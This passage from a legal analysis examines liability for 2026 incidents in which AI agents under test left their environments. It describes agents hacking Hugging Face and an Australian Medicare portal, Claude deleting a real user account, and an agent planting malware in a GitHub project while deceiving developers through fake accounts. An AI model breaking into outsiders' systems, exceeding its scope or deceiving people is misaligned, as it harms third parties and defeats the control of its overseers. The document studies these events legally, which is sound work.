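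The case would be much stronger if an employee had watched agents enter Hugging Face on 11 July and let them continue, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

### Can recklessness fill the gap?

Law firms disagreed about these questions within days of the disclosures. Alston & Bird (2026) wrote on 30 July that a human who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime, but that the question was more complex for an autonomous agent. On 3 August, three Ballard Spahr lawyers argued in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) that the CFAA could already cover the conduct. They pointed to the word "recklessly" in (a)(5)(B) and said that a company that disables a highly capable model's safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks could be disregarding a known risk.

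Under (a)(5)(B), the damage can be reckless, but the access must be intentional. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on this offence lists intentional access without authorisation as the first thing the government must prove. A company that recklessly lets a model out has been reckless about the access as well as the damage, so the provision does not cover it.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues rely on don't close this gap. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a CFAA claim proceed after a remote software update allegedly damaged a car. Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, though not to damage anything. Morris also meant his worm to enter strangers' computers. In neither case had the defendant tried to keep its software off the computers it entered.

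Above the Law, a legal news site, took the other side and compared the OpenAI test to a crash test in which engineers remove the brakes. It argued that removing a model's guardrails was standard practice for measuring its hacking ability, and that OpenAI had shown it intended to contain the models. The argument is persuasive about intent but less so about recklessness, because engineers who had seen a car get through the barrier would be expected to clear the street before the next run. The article may also have been based only on the early disclosures, as most of the first commentary was, and not on the later technical report, which described the warnings in May and June.

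Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, the containment they relied on and who approved any reduction in safeguards. A good record could defeat an accusation of recklessness. But a record showing that staff expected a model to attack outsiders and proceeded anyway could provide the evidence of intent that is otherwise missing.

### Executive Order 14409

Prosecutors decide whether to charge anyone, and President Trump had given them instructions shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, is mostly about protecting government systems and working with companies on AI security, but Section 4 directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. It specifically mentions people who obtain data unlawfully with AI agents and then use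 it for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

The order creates no offences, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes. It relies on existing statutes against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. A president can make prosecution more likely but cannot remove the word "intentionally" from a statute, and a private claimant gains nothing from the attorney general's priorities. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstated what the order can do when they wrote that companies now faced criminal and civil exposure that hadn't existed a few months earlier.

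Labs can also cite a 2022 Justice Department policy that directs prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research conducted in a way designed to avoid harm. The department wrote the policy for a different situation, in which a researcher looks for flaws in the computer he or she enters. The policy also binds only the department, so it would not stop a hacked company from suing.

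### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under the CFAA came on 4 August 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI feature called the Assistant that can look for products on a user's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity that the Assistant was not welcome on its site, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents off Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, vacated that order.

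The ruling depended on how the product worked. The Assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. It was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary users into criminals.

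A ruling that clears a developer may not protect OpenAI. If a model is a tool, someone has to be using it, and OpenAI's in-house test had no customer to whom a court could attribute the access. The agents ran on OpenAI's instructions in OpenAI's environment. Ropes & Gray warn that courts may rule differently when a system contacts another company's servers without a user in between, which describes the Hugging Face attack well. The ruling also relied on the Assistant's inability to work wholly independently (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026)), whereas OpenAI's agents worked for days without anyone directing their individual steps.

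The ruling therefore helps a claimant show that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face, but not that it did so intentionally. Perplexity's users had at least asked the Assistant to go to Amazon.

Irregular's tests are a harder case. Anthropic's software passed Claude's commands to tools in Irregular's environment, so the machines that contacted outsiders were probably Irregular's. Anthropic could compare itself to Perplexity, which only sent instructions to somebody else's computer. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Anthropic wrote the prompt, while Perplexity's users wrote their own requests. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be accessing a site. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what each provider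 does, with inconsistent results and high defence costs.

The decision is also limited because it concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. The judges did not rule on authorisation or the $5,000 threshold, and said that Perplexity might still be liable in tort. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

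### California's "causes to be accessed"

California's own hacking statute, the CDAFA, may suit a victim better. Penal Code section 502(c)(7) applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. The owner can sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum, and recover what it reasonably spent checking whether the intruder altered or deleted anything. The court may also award legal fees, and punitive damages if the defendant acted with malice, fraud or oppression. At least one of the lawsuits filed against OpenAI since September relies on this statute.

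The CDAFA's phrase "causes to be accessed" seems to describe a lab that sets a hacking model to work. In *Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the CDAFA was broader than the CFAA, but said the focus was "still on the person accessing or causing the access", and found that this person was the user. In an in-house test, that person would most obviously be the lab. A California state court could also disagree with the Ninth Circuit, because a federal court's interpretation of a state statute does not bind it.

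The word "knowingly" is a greater obstacle. Just Security explains that in ordinary criminal statutes it means the defendant was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. OpenAI would say it did not know its agents were in Hugging Face's systems until after the attack. A claimant would reply that the statute protects "any computer", so knowing that the agents were getting into outsiders' computers in general should be enough. The evidence that OpenAI knew even this is incomplete. Its staff knew that agents had reached the internet, but may not have noticed in May that the agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials.

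Section 502(j) of the same statute treats a person who causes access "by any means" from another jurisdiction as having personally accessed the computer in both places. That wording helps a claimant argue that the legislature meant to cover indirect access, though the subsection is about where a case can be brought. AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but the claimant would still have to prove knowledge.

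### Trespass to chattels

A victim can also sue for trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property against interference. The victim must show that the defendant meant to interfere with the property and that the interference harmed the property or its owner's use of it, but need not show that the defendant meant to cause harm.

*Intel v. Hamidi* is the leading California authority on the second requirement. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employees. The California Supreme Court ruled four to three that the emails had not caused the required harm. A hacked company can distinguish its case from *Hamidi* if the intruder deleted data or impaired a server. In *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek* (1996), a California appeals court had allowed a similar claim against the parents of teenagers who used a computer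 to search for a telephone company's access codes and overburdened its system. The *Hamidi* court did not overrule that decision.

Intent is easier to prove in trespass than under hacking law, because an honest mistake is ordinarily no defence to trespass. Someone who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel, mistaking it for his own, has still interfered with it deliberately. The human tester who mistyped an address could therefore be liable in trespass, though not guilty of hacking.

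This could help the company that shared a name with Irregular's invented target. The company could argue that people at Anthropic and Irregular sent Claude to attack whatever had that name, wrongly believing they had permission. Claude then deleted a user account, which is some evidence of harm. Irregular would reply that it had specified addresses inside the simulated network, so nobody intended the model to touch anything else. Hugging Face can't make the company's argument, because nobody directed the agents at any target resembling Hugging Face.

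Both would have an easier case under Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for models that behave like intentional wrongdoers.

### The Computer Misuse Act

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires at least as much intent as the CFAA. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person need not intend to access any particular computer, so someone who released a worm like Morris's would commit the offence. But a lab that meant its model to attack only a practice network intended no unauthorised access.

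Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. It therefore has much the same limitation as (a)(5)(B) in the United States. The statute also gives victims no right to sue, so a hacked British company would have to rely on negligence or another civil claim.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in the law here and raises the question of whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online. Krook would go further and make developers liable for some public harms and systemic risks through strict liability offences, which require no proof of a guilty mind. The choice of standard would matter for the 2026 tests. A recklessness offence might cover a lab that restarted its tests two days after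 discovering that agents had taken over part of the environment. It probably would not cover a lab whose contractor had left a connection open without either of them noticing, but a negligence offence might.

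## Government testers and foreign victims, June to October 2026

Governments were directly involved in two of the 2026 incidents. In July, AI models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. In June, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. Anyone who sues a state faces special rules on government liability. Both incidents also crossed borders, so a court would have to decide which country's law applies.

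### AISI's July tests

AISI ran seven models 122 times against two practice networks, with internet access on and the developers' classifiers off by design. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of them came from one sustained effort. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that planting code in a public GitHub project would give it control of a computer in the practice network. It submitted a change containing malware and emailed developers under false names. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the project's maintainer. Demir began to doubt himself after the agent argued with him and used a second fake account to vouch for the change. He then ran the code in his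 own sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

### Does a planned risk make negligence easier to prove?

AISI opened its connection on purpose, so a claimant would not need to find out who left it open. That makes the breach easier to identify, but AISI can argue that the connection was worth the risk because realistic tests show the public what attackers could do. Irregular could hardly argue this about an accidental connection. Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 lets an English court consider whether requiring a precaution would prevent or discourage a "desirable activity".

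This argument supports limited internet access better than unlimited access. AISI wrote that the agents needed the internet to download tools, and that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It could therefore have used them here, probably with little effort. The runs began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this severe, but Willison (2026), a software developer, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up.

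The lack of live monitoring is even harder to defend, because an evaluator can give a model internet access and still watch what it does. AISI learned of the problem only when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. Someone watching the most serious run could presumably have stopped it much earlier.

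AISI also did not plan every part of the risk. SC Media reports that some agents on the harder practice network received the prompt for the easier one. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

I think a claimant could probably prove carelessness, at least over monitoring, but the claim would probably still fail for lack of damage. AISI found no real-world harm. Demir lost time and the agent briefly had access to his sandbox, but English negligence law does not compensate worry or annoyance alone. GitHub probably spent money helping to clean up, but that looks like purely financial loss. The position would be different if the maintainer had accepted the code and it had wiped the computers of people who installed it.

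### Suing the British government

Until the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, nobody could sue the Crown, the legal name for the British state, in tort. Section 2 of the act made it liable for torts by its employees and agents as if it were a private person. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), so a claimant would ordinarily sue that department. A model is not an employee, so the claimant would have to show that a person who worked there was negligent, for example in approving open access. A court could award damages, but section 21 prevents it from issuing an injunction against the Crown in such a claim.

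*Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is a helpful precedent for a victim. Three officers in charge of young offenders working on an island went to bed instead of watching them. Several of the boys left at night and damaged a yacht moored nearby. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, even though the boys had done the damage. AISI similarly had charge of agents that could harm outsiders, and failed to watch them closely. But the yacht had suffered physical damage, and only a few boats were within the boys' reach. A model on the open internet can reach almost anyone, so a judge might worry about the number of possible claims.

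Demir would probably have to sue in England. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign states from most lawsuits in American courts, with an exception for some injuries and property damage inside the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware sent by email. A federal appeals court dismissed his case because part of the alleged tort took place abroad. AISI presumably made its decisions about the test in Britain, so the same reasoning would probably defeat a claim in Texas.

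### If an American agency had run the tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also evaluates advanced models. If it had run the same tests, a victim would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act (1946). Sovereign immunity protects the federal government from being sued without its consent, but the act waives that immunity for many negligent acts by federal employees.

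One exception covers "discretionary" functions. The Supreme Court set out a two-part test for it in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine the government had licensed. The exception applies only if the employee had a choice and the choice was of a kind that involves public policy. An employee has no choice if a binding rule prescribes what to do.

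The exception would probably protect the agency if it deliberately allowed internet access to learn what a dangerous model can do, because that decision involves weighing public benefits against public risks. A victim would have a better chance of suing if staff sent the model the wrong prompt, because that involves no policy choice. If a binding agency rule required live monitoring, the exception would not cover a failure by staff to follow it.

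The act also does little for foreigners. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that it excludes all claims for injuries suffered in another country, even if the careless decision was made in the United States. A British developer whose computer was damaged by an American agency's test could not sue under it. No victim could rely on the rule about abnormally dangerous activities either, because the court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military plane's sonic boom, that the act does not permit strict liability.

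### What Anthropic and OpenAI contributed

AISI chose the network, the prompts and the monitoring, so it would probably bear most of the fault. A company that supplies something dangerous to a competent specialist is not usually liable for the specialist's mistakes, but it could be if it knew that the specialist was taking an unreasonable risk. OpenAI promised in August to review how it assesses requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards, but its post does not show how much it knew about AISI's set-up in July.

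A claimant might also blame the models themselves. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference could be evidence that Anthropic's training left its model more dangerous than necessary. However, the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents used.

The timing could matter more for Anthropic, which had found by 24 July that Claude had attacked real organisations during Irregular's tests. AISI's runs started the next day. A claimant would want to know whether Anthropic had warned AISI, and whether a warning would have changed anything when OpenAI's disclosure had not. If a court held a developer liable for the same damage as AISI, it could divide the cost between them according to responsibility under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

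### The agent that broke into the Medicare portal

Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that OpenAI's agent in the Australian case was assigned to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, so this was not a hacking test. The unreleased model ran in what the newspaper describes as an internal training and evaluation environment. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI called the exercise an "internal evaluation". Like AISI's, this was an open-door case, because the task involved searching the internet.

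The agent first tried to get non-public data from another government body and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI told the government that it had no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo, reporting on the October hearing, lists credentials among what the agent viewed. The discrepancy could affect damages, because an agency has to replace credentials that an intruder has seen.

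The table gives Australian dates, most of which come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The break-in took place on 18 June in the United States.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
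| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, reads the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident | 97 |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training as they work. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company had told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

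In a negligence claim, OpenAI could argue that nobody expects a model to break into a server while looking up health statistics. That argument is weaker for Hugging Face, where OpenAI had told the models to hack. But if staff had noticed by June that agents had used leaked credentials in May, the break-in would be much easier to call foreseeable. Even then, the government's loss is mostly staff time and the cost of moving data to a newer system, and Australian courts compensate such losses only in limited circumstances.

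### Did OpenAI break Australian law?

The most obvious offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code. A person "causes" access under the code if their conduct substantially contributes to it, so an employee who started the agent could meet that requirement. The prosecution would also have to prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI did.

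Under section 12.3 of the code, Australian prosecutors can prove a company's state of mind by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence. An argument that OpenAI tolerated agents that ignored boundaries would fit this provision better than American law, which looks at the state of mind of individual employees. But OpenAI's tolerance of risky tests may not amount to tolerance of break-ins, and prosecutors have rarely used the provision.

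HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, though no court has ruled on this. The article also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation, but the reason it gives is that nobody had formally reported a crime. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

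On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One suggests an offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply if a company developed a model that behaved harmfully and had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor would no longer need to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The court would instead examine the company's monitoring and containment, much as it would in a negligence case, but could impose a criminal penalty.

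### Is late notice a separate wrong?

OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after documenting the break-in. Existing statutes mostly do not make such a delay unlawful, though a new one could. Australia's data breach rules require an organisation to report certain breaches of personal information that it holds. They do not require a company to report a breach that its model caused at another organisation, and this breach apparently exposed no personal information.

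American law has a similar gap. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The company had sent the European Commission a report about agents that had hijacked a German wiki. The reporting deadlines of two and 15 days come from the voluntary code of practice, although Fortune attributes them to Article 55 of the AI Act. The report goes to a regulator, which may not tell the victim.

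The government could bring an ordinary negligence claim without a statute. OpenAI's agent had exposed the weakness, and the government had little chance of finding out by itself, so a court could well hold that OpenAI had a duty to warn it. OpenAI's later 48-hour notice to New South Wales suggests that a quick warning was practical, even before OpenAI had all the facts. But the government could recover only for loss that the delay caused. If criminals had used the same flaw in late August, the delay might have caused large losses. If there was no second intruder and no evidence was lost in the meantime, it may have caused almost no compensable damage.

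News reports differ on what Australia has decided to do about this. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report rogue models immediately. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that it sets no start date. HeadTopics expects companies that report promptly to receive some protection from penalties. That would reduce the incentive to stay silent, provided the protection does not extend to victims' claims for compensation.

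### Which country's law applies?

Suppose a lab in California hires an Israeli firm to test a model, and the model breaks into a software company's servers in Lyon. The company restores its data from a backup, but spends €100,000 on investigators and loses €200,000 in sales.

A French court would apply the European Union's Rome II Regulation. Article 4 generally selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the careless act happened elsewhere. The servers and the business are both in Lyon, so French law would govern the claims against both defendants, although neither is European. The court could take account of safety rules in California and Israel when it judged the defendants' conduct. If the servers had been in Ireland, the parties would probably argue about whether the damage occurred there or in France.

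French law could help the company considerably. It is open to claims for financial loss, and Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes whoever has custody of a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of carelessness. French courts define custody as use, direction and control. The company would have to persuade a court that an AI model can be a "thing", which is unsettled. The lab and the tester would then each argue that the other had control.

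A California court would instead ask whether the two countries' laws really differ, whether each country has an interest in applying its own, and whose interest would suffer more if the court ignored it. In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), the California Supreme Court gave great weight to the interest of the place where a defendant had acted. By that reasoning, California law could govern the lab's decisions, but this is not certain, because France has an interest in compensating a French business. If it did, AB 316 would stop the lab from blaming the model's autonomy, but the economic loss rule might prevent the company from recovering any of its €300,000. The court could also apply a different country's law to the tester.

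The company would therefore probably prefer to sue in France. Article 14 of the Civil Code lets French claimants sue foreigners there, but a California court may refuse to enforce the judgment if the French court's jurisdiction rested only on the claimant's nationality. The company would need a stronger connection, such as the damage in Lyon or the lab's having a French office, and even that might not satisfy a California judge. If the lab had assets in France, the company could collect from those instead.

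It is harder to predict which country's law applies when a government runs the test, because Rome II does not cover a state's liability for exercising state authority. In *Zubaydah v Foreign Office* (2023), British intelligence officers had allegedly sent the CIA questions to use on a prisoner held at secret sites abroad. The UK Supreme Court applied English law rather than the laws of the countries where he was held. AISI's tests are far less sensitive and may not count as an exercise of state authority. If they do, an English court might apply English law to Demir's claim even though he was in Texas. An Australian court hearing a claim over the Medicare portal would have a simpler task, because under *Renault v Zhang* (2002) it applies the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which in substance was probably Australia.

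## Contracts, insurance and audit laws after the incidents

The contract between a lab and its tester largely determines what they owe each other, though a court can decide what they owe the victim. No lab has published a full contract with an outside tester, as far as public reporting shows, and the excerpts OpenAI released in 2025 do not cover who pays for accidents. The clauses discussed below are therefore ones that are common in commercial contracts or that commentators have proposed since the summer.

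### The clauses that divide the loss

A contract for a security test normally lists the targets, the systems the tester must leave alone and the conditions for stopping. A column in SC Media argues that such terms are too narrow for AI evaluations because they depend on the test environment working as both parties expect. A lab and a tester could agree on a clear scope but run the test on a network with an open connection. The scope clause can still affect how they divide the loss. If it made the lab responsible for telling the model which systems were off limits, the tester could blame the lab for a prompt that left them out.

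If the contract has the tester guarantee that the test environment is isolated, an open connection is a breach no matter how careful the tester was. If the tester promises only reasonable care, the lab has to prove that the tester was careless.

The victim can't ordinarily enforce either promise. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), a worker sued the payroll company that her employer had hired. The California Supreme Court rejected her contract claim because an outsider can enforce a contract only if benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties. A promise to protect "third-party systems" would give a hacked company an argument, so a tester's lawyers would probably add a clause excluding such claims. The victim could still use the promise in a negligence claim, as evidence that the tester had undertaken to keep outsiders safe.

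A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over a year. Whether it covers a lab's claim for contribution depends on the wording. A cap on "all claims arising out of this agreement, in contract or tort" would probably cover it, while a cap on damages for breach of contract might not. California courts usually enforce caps between businesses, but the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a cap cannot limit damages for wilful injury. The same court refused to enforce a release of liability for gross negligence in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city camp. A lab could argue that this reasoning extends to caps, and that leaving a connection open for about six months was grossly negligent.

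An indemnity can be worth more than the victim's damages because it often covers legal costs too. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield* (2008), a window maker had promised to defend a housing developer against claims over its windows. The window maker had to pay the developer's defence costs even though a jury found that it had not been negligent.

### Records, notice and rechecking old runs

The SC Media column is mostly about what happens when someone discovers a defect months after a test. It proposes three terms.

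The first is a dated record of every run, showing the test software version, the actual network access, the targets, the safeguards in place and where the tester keeps the evidence. A promise that "the environment is isolated" does not replace this record, which is useful when that promise turns out to be false.

The second term is a broader duty of notice. Most contracts require the tester to notify a client only if something goes wrong in that client's own test. Under the column's proposal, the tester would also have to warn a client about a serious defect in any system used in the client's runs, even if the tester found the defect while working for someone else. The third term would let a client require the tester to check old runs for the faulty configuration and report the result.

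A broader duty to give notice would not have changed much in July, because Irregular warned OpenAI within days of learning about the open connection. The delay came before Irregular learned of it, and a duty to give notice does not help until someone knows of the defect.

Better records might have made a bigger difference. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, although that run had used the same route to the internet as a later run. With a record of each run's network access, the two companies could have searched for every run with that configuration instead of relying on what the transcripts appeared to show.

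These records would also help victims, because a court can order either company to produce them. Some testers may therefore prefer to keep fewer, but a tester without records has trouble proving that the lab approved a configuration or that a particular run never reached the internet.

### A worked example

Suppose a model gets onto the internet through a tester's misconfigured network and causes a California company $2 million in recoverable economic loss. A jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the tester, 30 per cent to the lab and 10 per cent to the company, which had a weak password.

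The company's own fault reduces its claim to $1.8 million. California keeps joint liability for economic loss, so the company can collect the full amount from the lab. The lab can then seek the tester's share, $1.2 million. If their contract caps the tester's liability to the lab at $500,000, the lab recovers only that amount and bears the remaining $1.3 million, more than twice its own $600,000 share.

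The cap protects the tester only if the victim collects from the lab, because a contract between the two companies does not bind the victim. If the victim collects the $1.8 million from the tester, the tester can recover $600,000 from the lab and bears the remaining $1.2 million. Most victims would rather pursue the lab, which has more money. A cautious tester would still ask the lab to indemnify it for anything above the cap.

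| Arrangement | Victim receives | Lab bears | Tester bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, no special terms | $1.8 million | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Joint liability, $500,000 cap, victim collects from the lab | $1.8 million | $1.3 million | $500,000 |
| Joint liability, $500,000 cap, victim collects from the tester | $1.8 million | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Joint liability, lab indemnifies the tester in full | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | Nothing |
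| Joint liability, tester has no money | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | Nothing |
| Several liability only, both can pay | $1.8 million | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Several liability only, tester has no money | $600,000 | $600,000 | Nothing |

A full indemnity from the lab would have to be clearly worded. In *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975), the California Supreme Court explained that an indemnity clause that does not mention the protected party's own negligence usually does not cover that party's active negligence. Leaving a network open could well count as active negligence. If the clause failed for that reason, the tester would be back in the position shown in the first row.

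Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The lab owes $600,000 regardless of any cap in the contract, because it never pays the tester's share. The victim bears the risk that the tester cannot pay, and in the last row it loses $1.2 million for that reason alone.

### What ordinary insurance covers

The outcomes in the rows where the tester has no money might change if the tester were insured. A general liability policy, the standard business policy for injuries to outsiders, covers accidental bodily injury and property damage. American policies usually define property damage as physical injury to tangible property or loss of its use, and exclude electronic data. The defendant's policy may therefore not cover a company's loss from copied or deleted files, and negligence law may not clearly allow the company to recover for that loss either.

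An insured company can argue that its policy applies when the victim has lost the use of a tangible object. In *Eyeblaster v. Federal Insurance* (2010), a man alleged that an online advertising company had infected his computer with software that made it freeze. A federal appeals court held that the company's insurer had to defend the case because the man had lost the use of his computer. A victim whose servers stopped working would be in a similar position, unlike one whose servers kept running while an intruder copied files.

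Cyber insurance is a closer fit. These policies commonly pay the policyholder's own costs after an attack and cover claims that a failure of its security harmed someone else. A lab or tester would rely on the second kind of cover, but its insurer might argue that a company that switched off a model's safeguards and told it to hack had not suffered a security failure in the ordinary sense. A tester may also have professional liability insurance against mistakes in its services, though some of these policies exclude hacking.

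The victim's cyber insurer may cover the loss first. It can then usually sue whoever caused the loss, as insurers did against Blackbaud in Delaware, so a lab could face a claim from the insurer even if the victim did not want to sue.

Insurance may also affect which claims a victim brings. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for losses that the policyholder caused wilfully. A victim might plead intentional trespass to keep its own weak security out of the case, but if it wins, the defendant's insurer may refuse to pay. This hardly matters if the defendant is a large lab, but a victim who sues a small tester could win a judgment it can't collect. California also bars insurance for punitive damages, so defendants would have to pay the extra awards that Weil proposes themselves.

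### The AI exclusions

In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms arising out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for its directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies, which applies to the use, deployment or development of almost any AI. These exclusions affect policyholders only if their insurer adds them to the policy.

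Courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, so a break-in by Claude or GPT would probably fall within either exclusion. Verisk's exclusion would make little difference to a victim that lost only data, because general liability insurance hardly covers data loss. It would matter much more if a test system disabled hospital equipment and injured a patient, because a general liability policy would otherwise cover that kind of harm.

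National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares these exclusions with the early history of cyber insurance. Traditional policies at first covered some computer attacks without mentioning them. Insurers then excluded them, and a separate cyber insurance market developed. Insurers now sell AI policies too, but a tester signing a contract this year cannot assume its older policies cover a hack by a client's model. A careful lab would ask to see the tester's policy, since a promise of indemnity from a small uninsured firm may be worth little.

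### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026). In the filing, Anthropic warns that models could gain access to third parties' systems against a user's wishes, and that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also says that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate." Anthropic says it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

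The warning about the whole industry applies to catastrophes, so a $2 million hack may still be insurable. Anthropic could easily pay for a loss of that size itself, since it reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026. The company has another reason to state its risks strongly, because investors may sue over risks it left out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

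Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, written for four advocacy groups, already cites the insurance warning in the filing's amended version of 10 November. The filing is weak evidence for a victim of the earlier tests, because it came after them and does not show what Anthropic expected in April. It would be much more useful against Anthropic after a similar accident in 2027.

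OpenAI has had trouble with insurers as well. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that people disputed the figure. The concern then was mainly copyright claims and a suit over a teenager's suicide, so the report is little help in estimating the price of cover for a hacking test. Cover of $300 million would pay for many intrusions like the known ones, but not for a long failure at a hospital network or a power company.

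### What the new audit laws require

Legislators responded to worries about AI partly by requiring or encouraging independent audits. The new laws are mostly about auditors, who typically check whether a lab follows its own safety procedures, rather than testers like Irregular, which run the model to see what it can do.

| Law | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|
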